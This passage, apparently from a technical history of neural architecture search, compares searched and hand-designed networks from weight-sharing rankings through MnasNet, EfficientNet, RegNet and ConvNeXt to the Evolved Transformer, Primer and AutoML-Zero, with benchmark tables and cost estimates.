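| Shared weights and true order, 64 image cells | 0.46 to 0.51 | 73% to 76% |
| One separate training run and true order, 64 image cells | 0.80 | 90% |

For the recurrent cells, shared weights ranked architectures no better than chance. In NAS-Bench-101, the rank correlation τ fell from 0.441 for cells with three nodes to 0.195 for cells with seven, so the ranking got worse as more architectures shared the same weights. Yu and colleagues mention that Bender and colleagues had earlier found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10, but Bender's group had trained the shared weights differently and checked only a small sample of architectures.

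In Zhang's experiments, shared weights could still identify bad architectures, but choosing among the good ones was almost impossible. The architecture that ranked first with shared weights was on average between 16th and 19th of 64 in the true order. In one run, τ moved between 0.1 and 0.7 over the last ten epochs, so the result of a search could depend on when it stopped. Zhang and colleagues raised τ to nearly 0.8 by giving each candidate its own copy of the shared weights and training it for only five more batches.

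Poor rankings explain much of the weak performance of ENAS and NAO. Yu and colleagues ran both methods on NAS-Bench-101, first with shared weights and then with the accuracies from the benchmark's table. They also calculated how likely each method's best result was to beat random sampling. If the best architecture from ten runs ranks *r*-th out of *N*, the probability that ten random draws are all worse is about (1 − *r*/*N*)¹⁰. With shared weights, NAO's best architecture ranked 19,552nd, which gives it a 62% chance (0.954¹⁰) of beating ten random draws.

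| Method | Average accuracy, shared weights | Average accuracy, separate training | Chance of beating ten random draws, shared weights | Chance of beating ten random draws, separate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 91.83% | 93.54% | 7% | 90% |
| NAO | 92.59% | 93.08% | 62% | 92% |

The search methods were the same in both cases, so the difference in results came from better scores. This is strong evidence that ENAS's controller can learn when its rewards are accurate, whatever its internal state contains. However, accurate rewards require training every candidate separately, which weight sharing was meant to avoid.

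Separate training is noisy too. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 random DARTS architectures with two different seeds, the τ between the two rankings was only 0.48. An architecture's accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average between seeds, which implies that seeds account for about a quarter of the variance among the 214 random architectures. Changing the number of cells also reordered the candidates, with some moving 18 places out of 32. This matters because DARTS searches with 8 cells but builds its final network with 20.

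Short training runs can mislead in the same way. In Li and Talwalkar's repeat of DARTS, four searches each produced a cell, and the cell with the lowest error after 100 epochs had the highest error after 600.

### Local search

The effect of noise is easiest to see in local search, a very simple method also called hill climbing. It starts with a random architecture and trains all its neighbors, which are the architectures that differ from it by one operation or connection. It then moves to the best neighbor and repeats until no neighbor is better.

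White, Nolen and Savani (2020), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, ran local search from every starting point in NAS-Bench-201, a smaller table of 15,625 architectures. Each architecture has six connections that can carry one of five operations, so it has 24 neighbors. They ran the search first on scores from single training runs, then on scores averaged over three runs per architecture to reduce noise, and finally on random numbers.

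| Scores | Architectures with no better neighbor | Starting points that lead to the best architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three runs | 21 | 47.4% |
| Single runs | 55 | 6.71% |
| Random numbers | 616 | 0.717% |

When scores were averaged over three training runs, local search found the best architecture from nearly half of all starting points, in about five rounds. Noise in the scores creates false peaks where the search gets stuck. On two larger benchmarks, local search with reduced noise beat random search, aging evolution and two model-based methods. With normal noise, it roughly matched one of the model-based methods. White and colleagues suggested that designers may have made search methods complicated mainly to cope with noisy scores, and that more consistent training would be as useful as new methods. However, averaging three runs triples the amount of training.

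Den Ottelander, Dushatskiy and colleagues independently reached a similar view of local search in *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search* (2020). They searched for networks that were both accurate and small. In NAS-Bench-101, random search, local search and two evolutionary methods gave almost the same results. The team then built a space in which the search chooses a block type for each of 14 positions in the network. There, random search was clearly worst, and local search nearly matched evolution.

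One of the three options at each position is to pass the data through unchanged, which makes the network smaller. A very small network needs this option at nearly every position, so random search seldom samples one. Local search can reach such a network by changing one position at a time.

The baselines and benchmarks remained in use after 2020. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning-based Neural Architecture Search* (2024) includes local search and a random agent among its comparisons, and *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) lists NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201 among its benchmark problems.

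## Efficient image networks and the hand-designed replies, 2018 to 2022

When Den Ottelander's team looked for networks that were both accurate and small, random search did clearly worse than the other methods. Many search spaces contain few bad architectures when accuracy is the only goal, but a phone also needs a fast network, and far fewer designs are both accurate and fast. Search had its clearest practical success on this problem, with a series of networks that Google introduced in 2018 and 2019. Over the next three years, researchers at Facebook, Google and elsewhere responded with networks designed mostly by hand.

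### A reward for accuracy and speed

The number of operations in a network is a poor guide to its speed, as NASNet's slowness on phones had shown. In *MnasNet*, Mingxing Tan and colleagues at Google therefore ran every candidate on a real phone and put the measured time into the reward:

$$ACC(m) \times \left(\frac{LAT(m)}{T}\right)^{w}$$

*ACC* is the accuracy of candidate *m*, *LAT* is its latency (the time it takes per image), and *T* is the target latency, 75 milliseconds in the main search. The exponent *w* sets how strongly latency affects the reward. Tan's team had found that doubling the latency usually raises accuracy by about 5% in relative terms, and they chose *w* so that two networks that differ by these amounts would get the same reward. That requires 1.05 × 2^*w* = 1, so *w* is about −0.07.

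The search itself used accuracies from short training runs, but the final accuracies show how the formula trades one goal against the other:

| Network | Accuracy | Latency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | 74.0% | 183 ms | 0.695 |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.0% | 75 ms | 0.720 |
| MnasNet-A1 | 75.2% | 78 ms | 0.750 |
| MnasNet-A3 | 76.7% | 103 ms | 0.750 |

MnasNet-A3 scores about the same as A1 on the search's reward, because it is 1.5 points more accurate but takes 32% longer. NASNet scores below MobileNetV2 despite its higher accuracy. Tan's team also tried a stricter reward, which multiplied accuracy by *T*/*LAT* for any network slower than the target and would give A3 only 0.558. The controller sampled mostly fast networks under the stricter reward. The softer one led it to sample a wider range of speeds, so the team could take three networks of different speeds from one search.

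The controller was the same as NASNet's and sampled about 8,000 candidates. The team trained each one for five epochs on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10, then fully trained the best 15. The search took 4.5 days on 64 TPUs, or 288 TPU-days.

MnasNet-A1 was 3.2 points more accurate than MobileNetV2 at nearly the same speed. That difference equals 1,600 validation images, far more than the variation between random seeds. A wider MobileNetV2 came within half a point of A1's accuracy but took 143 milliseconds.

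### What the search took from MobileNetV2

NASNet's designers had stacked copies of the same cells throughout the network. Tan's team divided the network into blocks and let the controller choose a different kind of layer for each. They based the choices on MobileNetV2. For each block, the controller could keep MobileNetV2's number of layers or change it by one, and could multiply the number of filters by 0.75, 1 or 1.25. The options included MobileNetV2's main component, the inverted bottleneck, which expands the data to more channels, filters each channel separately and then reduces the number of channels. They also included squeeze-and-excitation units, which were also designed by people.

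One experiment tested the new reward without the new search space. Using the latency reward in NASNet's cell space, the search found a network with 72.0% accuracy and a latency of 100 milliseconds, a third slower than the hand-designed MobileNetV2 at the same accuracy. The search beat MobileNetV2 only after people had rebuilt the search space around it.

Without squeeze-and-excitation in the search space, the best network reached 74.5% at 77 milliseconds, so those units account for about 0.7 of the 3.2 points. Much of the rest probably comes from the variation among layers, which the controller determined. MnasNet-A1 mixes 3×3 and 5×5 filters, while earlier mobile networks used only 3×3. When Tan's team repeated one kind of layer throughout, the variant closest to A1 in speed reached only 72.5%.

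The team did not compare A1 with random architectures from the same space, so nobody knows how many of these points a random one would have gained. They also used MobileNetV2's published accuracy, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

Another practical advantage of automatic search is that engineers can repeat it for a new target. With a latency limit of 22 milliseconds, a new search found a network with 66.0% accuracy. A thinner version of MnasNet-A1 reached 64.1% at about the same speed, and a thinner MobileNetV2 reached 60.3%.

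### MobileNetV3: search followed by hand changes

Google's next mobile network, described in *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019), came from two automatic methods and a round of manual work. For the larger of its two versions, the team found that the MnasNet search kept producing similar networks, so they started from MnasNet-A1. They then trimmed it with an existing algorithm called NetAdapt:

1. Propose many narrower versions of the current network, each of which cuts latency by at least 1% of the starting network's.
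2. Copy over the trained weights and train each version briefly.
3. Keep the version with the best ratio of accuracy change to latency change.
4. Repeat until the network is fast enough, then train it from scratch.

The proposals within a round can train in parallel, but each round has to wait for the winner of the last.

The manual changes were outside the search space. Near the end of the network, a 1×1 convolution expanded the data at each of the 49 positions in a 7×7 grid before the network averaged over the grid. The team moved this layer after the averaging step, so that it ran once instead of 49 times. This also made some earlier layers unnecessary and saved 7 milliseconds with almost no loss of accuracy. Halving the number of filters in the first layer saved another 2 milliseconds. A new activation function, which approximates the existing swish function with less computation, raised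 accuracy from 74.5% to 75.2% and added about a millisecond.

The finished network matched MnasNet-A1's accuracy of 75.2% but ran in 51 milliseconds instead of 71 when the team timed both on the same phone. The changes to the first and last layers account for roughly 9 of the 20 milliseconds saved, although savings measured at different stages may not add up exactly. The team did not report how much computing the search used. They wrote that how best to combine search with human intuition "remains an open question".

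The smaller version came from a new search with *w* = −0.15, because accuracy changes more steeply with latency in small networks. This version reached 67.4% accuracy in 15.8 milliseconds, compared with 60.8% in 16.6 milliseconds for a thinned MobileNetV2.

### EfficientNet: a small search and a rule for enlarging the result

Searching directly for a very large network would take too much computation, so Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, searched for a small one and worked out a rule for enlarging it. They reused the MnasNet search space and reward, but replaced latency in the reward with the number of operations and set a target of 400 million. The search produced EfficientNet-B0, which reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet with 5.3 million parameters. The 50-layer ResNet-50 reached 76.0% with 26 million parameters and ten times as many operations. Tan and Le did not report how much computation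 the search used.

An engineer can enlarge a network by adding layers (depth), adding channels (width) or feeding it larger images (resolution). Tan and Le's rule increases all three together, with one number φ for the overall size:

$$\text{depth} = \alpha^{\phi}, \quad \text{width} = \beta^{\phi}, \quad \text{resolution} = \gamma^{\phi}, \quad \alpha\beta^2\gamma^2 \approx 2$$

Doubling the depth doubles the number of operations, while doubling the width or resolution quadruples it, which is why β and γ are squared in the last condition. That condition ensures that each increase of 1 in φ roughly doubles the computation. A small grid search around B0 gave α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15. At φ = 2, the network is 1.44 times as deep and 1.21 times as wide as B0, takes images 1.32 times as large on each side, and needs about 3.7 times the operations.

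The largest version, B7, reached 84.3% with 66 million parameters, matching the previous best result, from an enlarged AmoebaNet with 557 million parameters. B7 also ran about six times as fast on a CPU as AmoebaNet, which was itself a searched design. EfficientNet-B4 reached 82.9% with 4.2 billion operations, while the hand-designed SENet had reached 82.7% with 42 billion.

The scaling rule was a human idea, and it helped hand-designed networks too. Tan and Le gave three networks roughly four times their original computation:

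| Starting network | Original accuracy | Best result from enlarging one dimension | Enlarging all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 78.1% | 78.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.0% | 76.8% | 77.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 79.1% | 81.1% |

B0 gained the most from the combined rule, perhaps because Tan and Le had fitted the coefficients to it. But B0 was already over 5 points ahead of MobileNetV2 before scaling, and not all of that lead came from the architecture. Tan and Le credited their results to better architectures, better scaling and training settings customized for EfficientNet. They used a modern training recipe, with heavy data augmentation and stochastic depth, but compared their results with published scores for networks that others had trained years earlier. Yang's team had already found that the training recipe mattered more than the choice of cell on CIFAR-10, and several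 groups now tested whether this was also true on ImageNet.

### RegNet: design rules from random networks

A search returns one network and usually no explanation of why it is good. In *Designing Network Design Spaces*, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) wanted to find design rules that people could understand and reuse. The team worked at Facebook AI Research and included Kaiming He, who had led the design of ResNet.

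"Designing Network Design Spaces" (2020) started with a space of about 10¹⁸ networks, built from a standard ResNet-style block in four stages. The number of blocks, their width and two other settings could vary from stage to stage. The paper sampled 500 networks at random, trained each for 10 epochs and looked at the whole distribution of errors instead of the best score. It then added a restriction, sampled another 500 networks and compared the two distributions. A restriction was useful if it made the space simpler without making the typical network worse.

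Using the same two extra settings in every stage made no difference. Requiring the later stages to be at least as wide as the earlier ones improved the distribution, and so did requiring them to have at least as many blocks. When the team plotted the 20 best networks that remained, they saw that width grew roughly in a straight line with depth. They turned this into a rule:

$$u_j = w_0 + w_a \cdot j$$

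Here *u_j* is the ideal width of block *j*, counting from zero. Blocks in a stage must have the same width, so the rule rounds each *u_j* to the nearest of a few allowed values on a logarithmic scale. Suppose *w*₀ and *w_a* are both 48, widths must double between stages, and the network has 11 blocks. The ideal widths are 48, 96, 144 and so on up to 528. After rounding, the network has one block of width 48, one of 96, three of 192 and six of 384.

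The restricted space, RegNet, has six free settings instead of 16 and contains about 3 × 10⁸ networks. Good networks are so common in it that the team could choose each final network as the best of 25 random draws. Training 100 sampled networks took about as much computation as training one ResNet-50 for 100 epochs.

Radosavovic and colleagues then retrained the EfficientNets using their own recipe of 100 epochs with weight decay as the only regularization. RegNetY, in the table below, is RegNet with squeeze-and-excitation added.

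| Network | Operations per image | GPU time for 64 images | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.4B | 34 ms | 75.1% |
| RegNetY, 0.4B | 0.4B | 19 ms | 74.1% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 1.0B | 68 ms | 76.6% |
| RegNetY, 0.8B | 0.8B | 22 ms | 76.3% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 4.2B | 240 ms | 78.8% |
| RegNetY, 4B | 4.0B | 68 ms | 79.4% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 9.9B | 504 ms | 78.5% |
| RegNetY, 8B | 8.0B | 113 ms | 79.9% |

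At a similar number of operations, the searched networks were more accurate than RegNet when small and less accurate when large. At the same speed on a GPU, RegNet was much more accurate. For example, the 4-billion-operation RegNetY and EfficientNet-B2 both took 68 milliseconds, and RegNetY was 2.8 points more accurate.

However, the plain recipe hurt the larger EfficientNets. B5 fell from its published 83.6% to 78.5%, below the smaller B4, which suggests that B5 needed the regularization that the recipe left out. With a stronger recipe the following year, a RegNetY of the same size reached 81.5% and B2 reached 80.4% at about the same speed, a lead for RegNet of about one point rather than three.

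People found RegNet's design rules by looking at plots, but they needed results from thousands of automatic trials to see them. RegNet's success therefore owes as much to random sampling as to hand design.

### ResNets with a modern recipe

Two groups asked how good the 2015 ResNet would be if it were trained as carefully as its successors. One was a mostly Google team that included Barret Zoph. In *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), they raised the accuracy of a 200-layer ResNet from 79.0% to 82.2% by changing only the training. Adding squeeze-and-excitation and small adjustments to the layers, both several years old by then, raised it to 83.4%.

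The training methods depended on one another. Training for 350 epochs instead of 90 lowered accuracy by half a point until the team added more regularization. Adding dropout also lowered accuracy until the team reduced the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. That reduction raised accuracy by 1.5 points.

Bello and colleagues also tested how to enlarge a network by fully training ResNets of many depths, widths and image sizes. Adding width worked best with 10 epochs of training, but adding depth was much better with 350. A rule derived from short runs or small networks can therefore fail on large networks. They argued that EfficientNet's rule had this weakness and increased image size too quickly. When they increased image size more slowly, EfficientNets also improved for a given speed.

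The ResNet-RS family of networks matched EfficientNet-B6 at 84.0% accuracy and trained 2.7 times as fast on TPUs and 3.3 times as fast on GPUs. EfficientNet-B6 had about a quarter of the parameters and used half the operations, so which is more efficient depends on the measure. EfficientNet's inverted bottlenecks do little arithmetic for each number they read from memory, and on TPUs and GPUs memory access often takes most of the time. EfficientNet-B7 was slightly more accurate than the largest ResNet-RS in that comparison, 84.7% against 84.4%, but took nearly three times as long to train.

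Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, left the architecture of ResNet-50 alone. The standard version available in the PyTorch software had 76.1% accuracy. They raised this to 80.4% with 600 epochs of training, stronger augmentation and a different loss function, among other changes. They then trained other networks with the same recipe and measured their speed on one GPU:

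| Network | Parameters | Images per second | Accuracy, earlier recipes | Accuracy, new recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6M | 2,537 | 76.1% | 80.4% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 7.8M | 2,365 | 79.1% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 9.2M | 1,787 | 80.1% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2M | 1,094 | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 12.0M | 1,082 | 81.6% | 81.4% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 19.0M | 561 | 82.9% | 81.6% |

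EfficientNet-B1 was 3 points more accurate than ResNet-50 at a similar speed with the earlier recipes, but 1.2 points less accurate with the new one. The new recipe had been tuned for ResNet-50, but B1 and B2 did at least as well with it as before. B4 did worse with it, and B4's published accuracy is still higher than that of any ResNet in the table.

Wightman and colleagues warned against reading such tables as a ranking of architectures. They tuned one training recipe for ResNet-50 and another for a small vision transformer, a newer kind of hand-designed image network. ResNet-50 scored 0.3 points higher than the transformer when both used the ResNet-50 recipe, and 1.2 points lower when both used the transformer recipe.

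### ConvNeXt: a hand-made series of changes

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, also updated the architecture, changing ResNet-50 step by step to resemble Swin, a vision transformer that had overtaken convolutional networks. They kept the computation roughly constant and averaged each result over three seeds.

| Change | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with the older recipe | 76.1% |
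| Newer recipe, 300 epochs | 78.8% |
| More blocks in the third stage | 79.4% |
| First layer reads separate 4×4 patches | 79.5% |
| Filter each channel separately and widen the network | 80.5% |
| Inverted bottleneck | 80.6% |
| Move the channel filters to the start of the block | 79.9% |
| Enlarge those filters from 3×3 to 7×7 | 80.6% |
| Only one activation function per block | 81.3% |
| Only one normalization layer per block | 81.4% |

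The recipe accounts for 2.7 of the 5.3 points and the architecture for the other 2.6. By the last step shown, the network outperformed the Swin model of similar size without using any operations specific to transformers.

This process resembled a search about ten steps deep, with very few trials at each step. A local search that accepts only improvements would have rejected moving the channel filters, because that lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The team kept the change because it reduced computation and made large filters practical, and the large filters then recovered the lost accuracy. They knew what to try because another hand-designed network already had this layout.

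The steps also show how much design rules depend on their setting. Radosavovic's team had found that inverted bottlenecks and using a separate filter for each channel made RegNets worse, yet both ended up in ConvNeXt. Inverted bottlenecks did even worse when the team tested larger RegNets with 100 epochs of training, so short training runs do not explain that result. But the two groups used different training recipes, and their networks differed in other ways.

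Searched networks still needed less arithmetic. EfficientNet-B4 had reached 82.9% with 4.2 billion operations, about as many as ConvNeXt used in these steps. But B4 used 380×380 images, and it ran slowly on a GPU in the timings by Wightman's team.

### Had search outpaced human design?

White, Safari and colleagues wrote in their survey that architecture search had "already outpaced the best human-designed architectures on many tasks", and named ImageNet as a notable example. Their ImageNet evidence came from 2018 and 2019 papers, including those on NASNet and AmoebaNet. Those networks had roughly matched the accuracy of the hand-designed SENet, though NASNet used far fewer operations. By 2021, retrained ResNets matched or beat most EfficientNets of the same speed on GPUs and TPUs, so the survey's claim was already out of date for ImageNet in general when it appeared.

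The highest ImageNet scores don't show whether search or human design works better, because they came from training on extra images. In early 2021, Bello's team listed 88.4% for an enlarged EfficientNet, and 88.6% and 89.2% for two hand-designed networks. The record of 90.2% came from a better training method.

The survey also mentions tasks with tight limits on memory or latency, where the claim is much stronger. None of the four replies included timings on a phone, and their advantage came from hardware that handles large, regular operations well. The larger MobileNetV3 reached 75.2% accuracy with 219 million operations, while a RegNetY with 400 million reached 74.1%, although its plain training recipe put it at a disadvantage. Search suited phone networks because people had already found the right components, and what remained was to tune dozens of widths, depths and filter sizes against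 measured running time.

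## The hand-designed transformer and the searches built on it, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, the year of NASNet, another group, mostly at Google, designed the transformer by hand and described it in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). Nearly all large language models are now built on it. Later searches started from the transformer, and most changed only its details.

### How the transformer works

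An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time, which leaves much of a GPU idle. Information from the first word also has to be retained through nine updates before it can affect the tenth. The transformer processes all the words at once and lets each one draw directly on every other.

The operation behind this is self-attention. Each word enters a layer as a vector, a list of numbers, and learned weights turn that vector into three new ones, a query, a key and a value. The layer compares every query with every key and uses the results to mix the values:

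$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and *d_k* is the length of a key. Dividing by the square root of *d_k* keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. As in DARTS, the softmax turns scores into shares. If a word's scores against the three words of a sentence are 2, 1 and 0, the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the word's output is the sum of the three values weighted by those shares. The weights change with the sentence, whereas a trained convolution applies the same filter to every input.

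Each layer runs eight attention operations in parallel, then passes each word separately through a small two-layer network called the feed-forward block. Each part has a skip connection and a normalization step. Attention ignores word order, so the team added a position code to each word's vector.

The larger of the transformer's two versions scored 28.4 BLEU in translating English to German, after training for 3.5 days on eight GPUs, or 28 GPU-days. The best earlier result was 26.36, from an ensemble of several networks that had taken over three times as much computation to train.

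### Where the design came from

A footnote in the paper records who did what. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Noam Shazeer proposed the scaling by √*d_k* and the parallel attention operations. Niki Parmar "designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated countless model variants". Hand design therefore included a lot of trial and error, though nobody published the number of variants or their total cost.

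Most of the transformer's parts already existed. Translation networks used attention to draw on the source sentence, but nearly always alongside a recurrent network. Other researchers had used self-attention for reading comprehension and summarization. Two translation networks, ByteNet and ConvS2S, had already replaced recurrence with convolutions to process words in parallel, but they needed more operations to connect words that were further apart. The skip connections came from ResNet. Vaswani and colleagues added the decision to rely on attention alone and the details that made it work.

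### Why the early searches could not have found it

Self-attention compares every position with every other and uses the results as weights. None of the main search spaces of 2016 to 2018 could express this. The image searches, from Zoph and Le's first one to DARTS, arranged convolutions, pooling and skip connections, and could combine their outputs only by adding or concatenating them. The text searches designed recurrent cells. Zoph and Le's text search could multiply two vectors, but only inside a cell that received the current word and the state left by the previous one, and the search could not change the loop over words.

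Running more trials in these search spaces, on any number of GPUs, would not have produced a transformer. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) observed that earlier searches for sequence models had always looked for better recurrent networks. Before searching for a better transformer, the researchers had to alter the NASNet space so that it could represent the existing one. As late as June 2019, *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* (So, 2019) stated that people had designed almost all of the non-recurrent networks used for sequences.

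Using transformers for vision was also a human idea. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut images into patches of 16×16 pixels and gave the patches to a transformer as if they were words. A 224×224 image becomes a sequence of 196 patches. With enough training images, this vision transformer matched or beat the best convolutional networks, although almost nothing in its design was specific to images. By 2022, researchers had modernized a ResNet into ConvNeXt to catch up with one of the vision transformer's successors.

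### The Evolved Transformer

David So and colleagues searched for designs for two cells, one for the encoder, which reads the source sentence, and one for the decoder, which writes the translation. The cells had 14 blocks in total, and each block could apply a different layer, normalization and activation function to each of its two inputs. Self-attention was one of the ready-made layers. The search space contained about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ networks, and the team filled the starting population with copies of the transformer.

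The search used evolution, and it trained directly on English-German translation because the team had found no smaller task that predicted the results well. Full training of one candidate took ten hours on a TPU chip, so So and colleagues saved time with a series of hurdles:

1. Train each new candidate for 60,000 steps and measure it.
2. After 5,000 candidates, set a hurdle at the average score of the current population.
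3. Give later candidates another 60,000 steps only if they clear the hurdle.
4. After 5,000 more, set a second hurdle from the longest-trained networks, and give candidates that clear both a further 120,000 steps.

More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates did not pass the first hurdle. The search therefore used 979 million training steps, whereas training every candidate for the full 240,000 steps would have taken 3.6 billion. At ten hours per 300,000 steps, that comes to about 1,360 TPU-days, or five days on the 270 TPU chips the search used. The team then fully trained the best 20 candidates and picked one.

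Smaller searches show how much the results depended on the starting point. The table gives the perplexity of the best network from each search, averaged over three searches of each kind. All the searches had about the same computing budget.

| Starting population | Training per candidate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | hurdles | 4.50 |
| Transformer | 30,000 steps | 4.53 |
| Transformer | 300,000 steps | 4.61 |
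| Random networks | hurdles | 5.23 |
| The transformer itself, without a search | – | 4.75 |

When the search started from random networks, it produced a model worse than the transformer, even though the search space contained the transformer and included attention as a single building block. Starting from the human-designed transformer mattered much more than using the hurdles.

The winning network kept the upper part of each transformer cell almost unchanged. Below it, the search added parallel branches with wide convolutions. So and colleagues trained it and the transformer 10 to 15 times at each of several sizes:

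| Transformer parameters | Transformer BLEU | Evolved Transformer BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0M | 21.3 | 22.0 | 0.7 |
| 45.8M | 27.3 | 27.7 | 0.4 |
| 61.1M | 27.7 | 28.2 | 0.5 |
| 124.8M | 28.5 | 28.9 | 0.4 |
| 210.4M | 28.8 | 29.0 | 0.2 |

The evolved networks had 3% to 5% more parameters in each row. Their advantage is larger when networks of equal quality are compared by size. So and colleagues stress in their abstract that the evolved network matched the large transformer's quality with 37.6% fewer parameters. But the gain in BLEU was smallest at the largest size, which was a bad sign because the field was about to build much larger models.

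A deeper version set a record of 29.8 BLEU, 0.1 above a hand-designed network that used convolutions. Two years later, *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reported 29.7 from a random search over the parts of one large transformer that had trained for three days on eight GPUs.

### An energy estimate that was too high

The Evolved Transformer became widely known for its supposed carbon footprint. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that the search had emitted 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, or 284 tonnes. Popular accounts then presented this as the emissions from training a single model.

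*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), co-written by all three designers of the Evolved Transformer, traced the error to the size of the candidates. Strubell's team had assumed that every step trained the large transformer on eight GPUs, which takes 8 × 0.00028 = 0.00224 GPU-hours. The search actually trained a smaller model on one chip with an eighth as much data per step, which would take about 0.00012 hours on the same type of GPU. The estimate was therefore 18.7 times too high, and the corrected figure for an average American data center is 15.2 tonnes. Google's chips and data center reduced that by about another factor of five, to roughly 3.2 tonnes.

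The designers conceded that their original paper had scattered the necessary details across several sections. They also calculated that using the evolved network in Meena, a Google chatbot, had saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, about 15 times what the search had produced. That saving assumes a comparison with an ordinary transformer that nobody trained for Meena, but the correction to the search's own emissions figure is simple arithmetic.

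### Testing whether improvements carry over

By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the transformer, and the best-known models used very few of them. For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 of these variants in one codebase at Google. They kept the training settings fixed and, where they could, held the number of either parameters or operations roughly constant. Their baseline already had two later human improvements, a better place for the normalization step and a better way to represent word positions.

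| Network | Loss (lower is better) | Language understanding | Summarization | Translation (BLEU) | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.838 | 71.66 | 17.78 | 26.62 | 3.50 |
| Evolved Transformer | 1.863 | 73.67 | 10.76 | 26.58 | 3.09 |
| Transformer with RMS normalization | 1.821 | 75.45 | 17.94 | 27.14 | 3.68 |
| Transformer with SwiGLU | 1.789 | 76.00 | 18.20 | 27.02 | 3.53 |

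The Evolved Transformer no longer outperformed the transformer at translation, the task used in its search, and it did much worse at summarization. It also trained more slowly, although it needed 11% fewer operations. The original comparison used different learning-rate schedules for the two models, so fixed settings may have put the Evolved Transformer at a disadvantage.

Two small hand-designed changes did better. RMS normalization simplifies the usual normalization step. SwiGLU changes the feed-forward block so that one set of values multiplies another and can switch it off.

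Most of the hand-designed changes failed as well, so the study is not evidence that people design better than searches do. To check whether they had built the variants wrongly, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing variant. Only two did better than the first attempt, and neither matched the ordinary transformer. They concluded that whether a change improves the transformer often depends on the code and task its inventors used to test it.

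### Primer: a search below the level of layers

In their next search, *Primer*, So, Mańke and colleagues (2021) removed attention from the list of building blocks. Each candidate was a program made of basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication, and attention had to be assembled from these. The space was hard to search. 78% of random programs as long as the transformer's became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. So and colleagues again started the population with copies of the transformer.

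The search scored candidates by how well they predicted text after a fixed amount of training time. A change that slowed each training step could still score better if the network then needed far fewer steps. With hurdles and shortened training, a candidate took about 1.1 hours on average, so the 25,000 candidates used roughly 1,150 TPU-days.

The winning program differed from the transformer in many ways, and people had to work out which differences mattered. One change multiplied some values by −1.12, to no effect. Another, which made queries and keys share weights, generally did harm. Two changes accounted for most of the gain:

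- The feed-forward block squares the output of its activation function, the ReLU, or max(0, *x*). An input of 3 now gives 9 instead of 3, and an input of −2 still gives 0.
- After computing queries, keys and values, the network passes each through a small convolution that combines every word with the two before it.

According to the abstract, Primer reduced the compute needed to train T5, a Google language model, by a factor of four. How much of that reduction came from the search depends on the baseline. The table shows the TPU-hours that three versions with 537 million parameters needed to reach a given perplexity. The improved T5 uses RMS normalization and SwiGLU, the changes that had done well in Narang's tests.

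| Perplexity | Original T5 | Improved T5 | Primer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 12.69 | not reached | 16,500 | 8,300 |

The hand-made improvements had already cut the compute needed to reach a perplexity of 13.25 by a factor of 3.4, and Primer cut it by a further factor of 1.2. At the lower perplexity, Primer's advantage over the improved T5 grew to a factor of two. So and colleagues warned that such ratios grow with longer training, because improvement slows as training continues and a weak network needs a very long time to make its last small gains.

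A factor of two is still a large saving, and unlike the Evolved Transformer's gain, it did not shrink as models grew. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer needed a third of the training compute to match a transformer similar to a small GPT-3. It did as well on 21 of 27 language tasks, better on five and worse on one. But that transformer lacked SwiGLU and RMS normalization. In models trained to fill in missing text instead of predicting the next word, Primer was only as good as the hand-improved transformer.

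### AutoML-Zero: starting from empty programs

Both transformer searches needed a human design as a seed. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) tested what evolution could produce without one. Real and colleagues represented a learning algorithm as three functions: Setup, which prepares the memory; Predict, which produces an answer for one example; and Learn, which adjusts the memory using the correct answer. All three began empty, and mutations filled them with any of 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives.

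In the first experiments, the team simplified the problem by allowing only the operations that a two-layer neural network needs, fixing the length of each function to that of a known solution, and generating the data with random two-layer networks. When the search used a single task, evolution copied the network's structure and wrote its weights directly into the program. When it used 100 tasks, each task needed different weights, and evolution rediscovered backpropagation, the standard method for computing how each weight should change.

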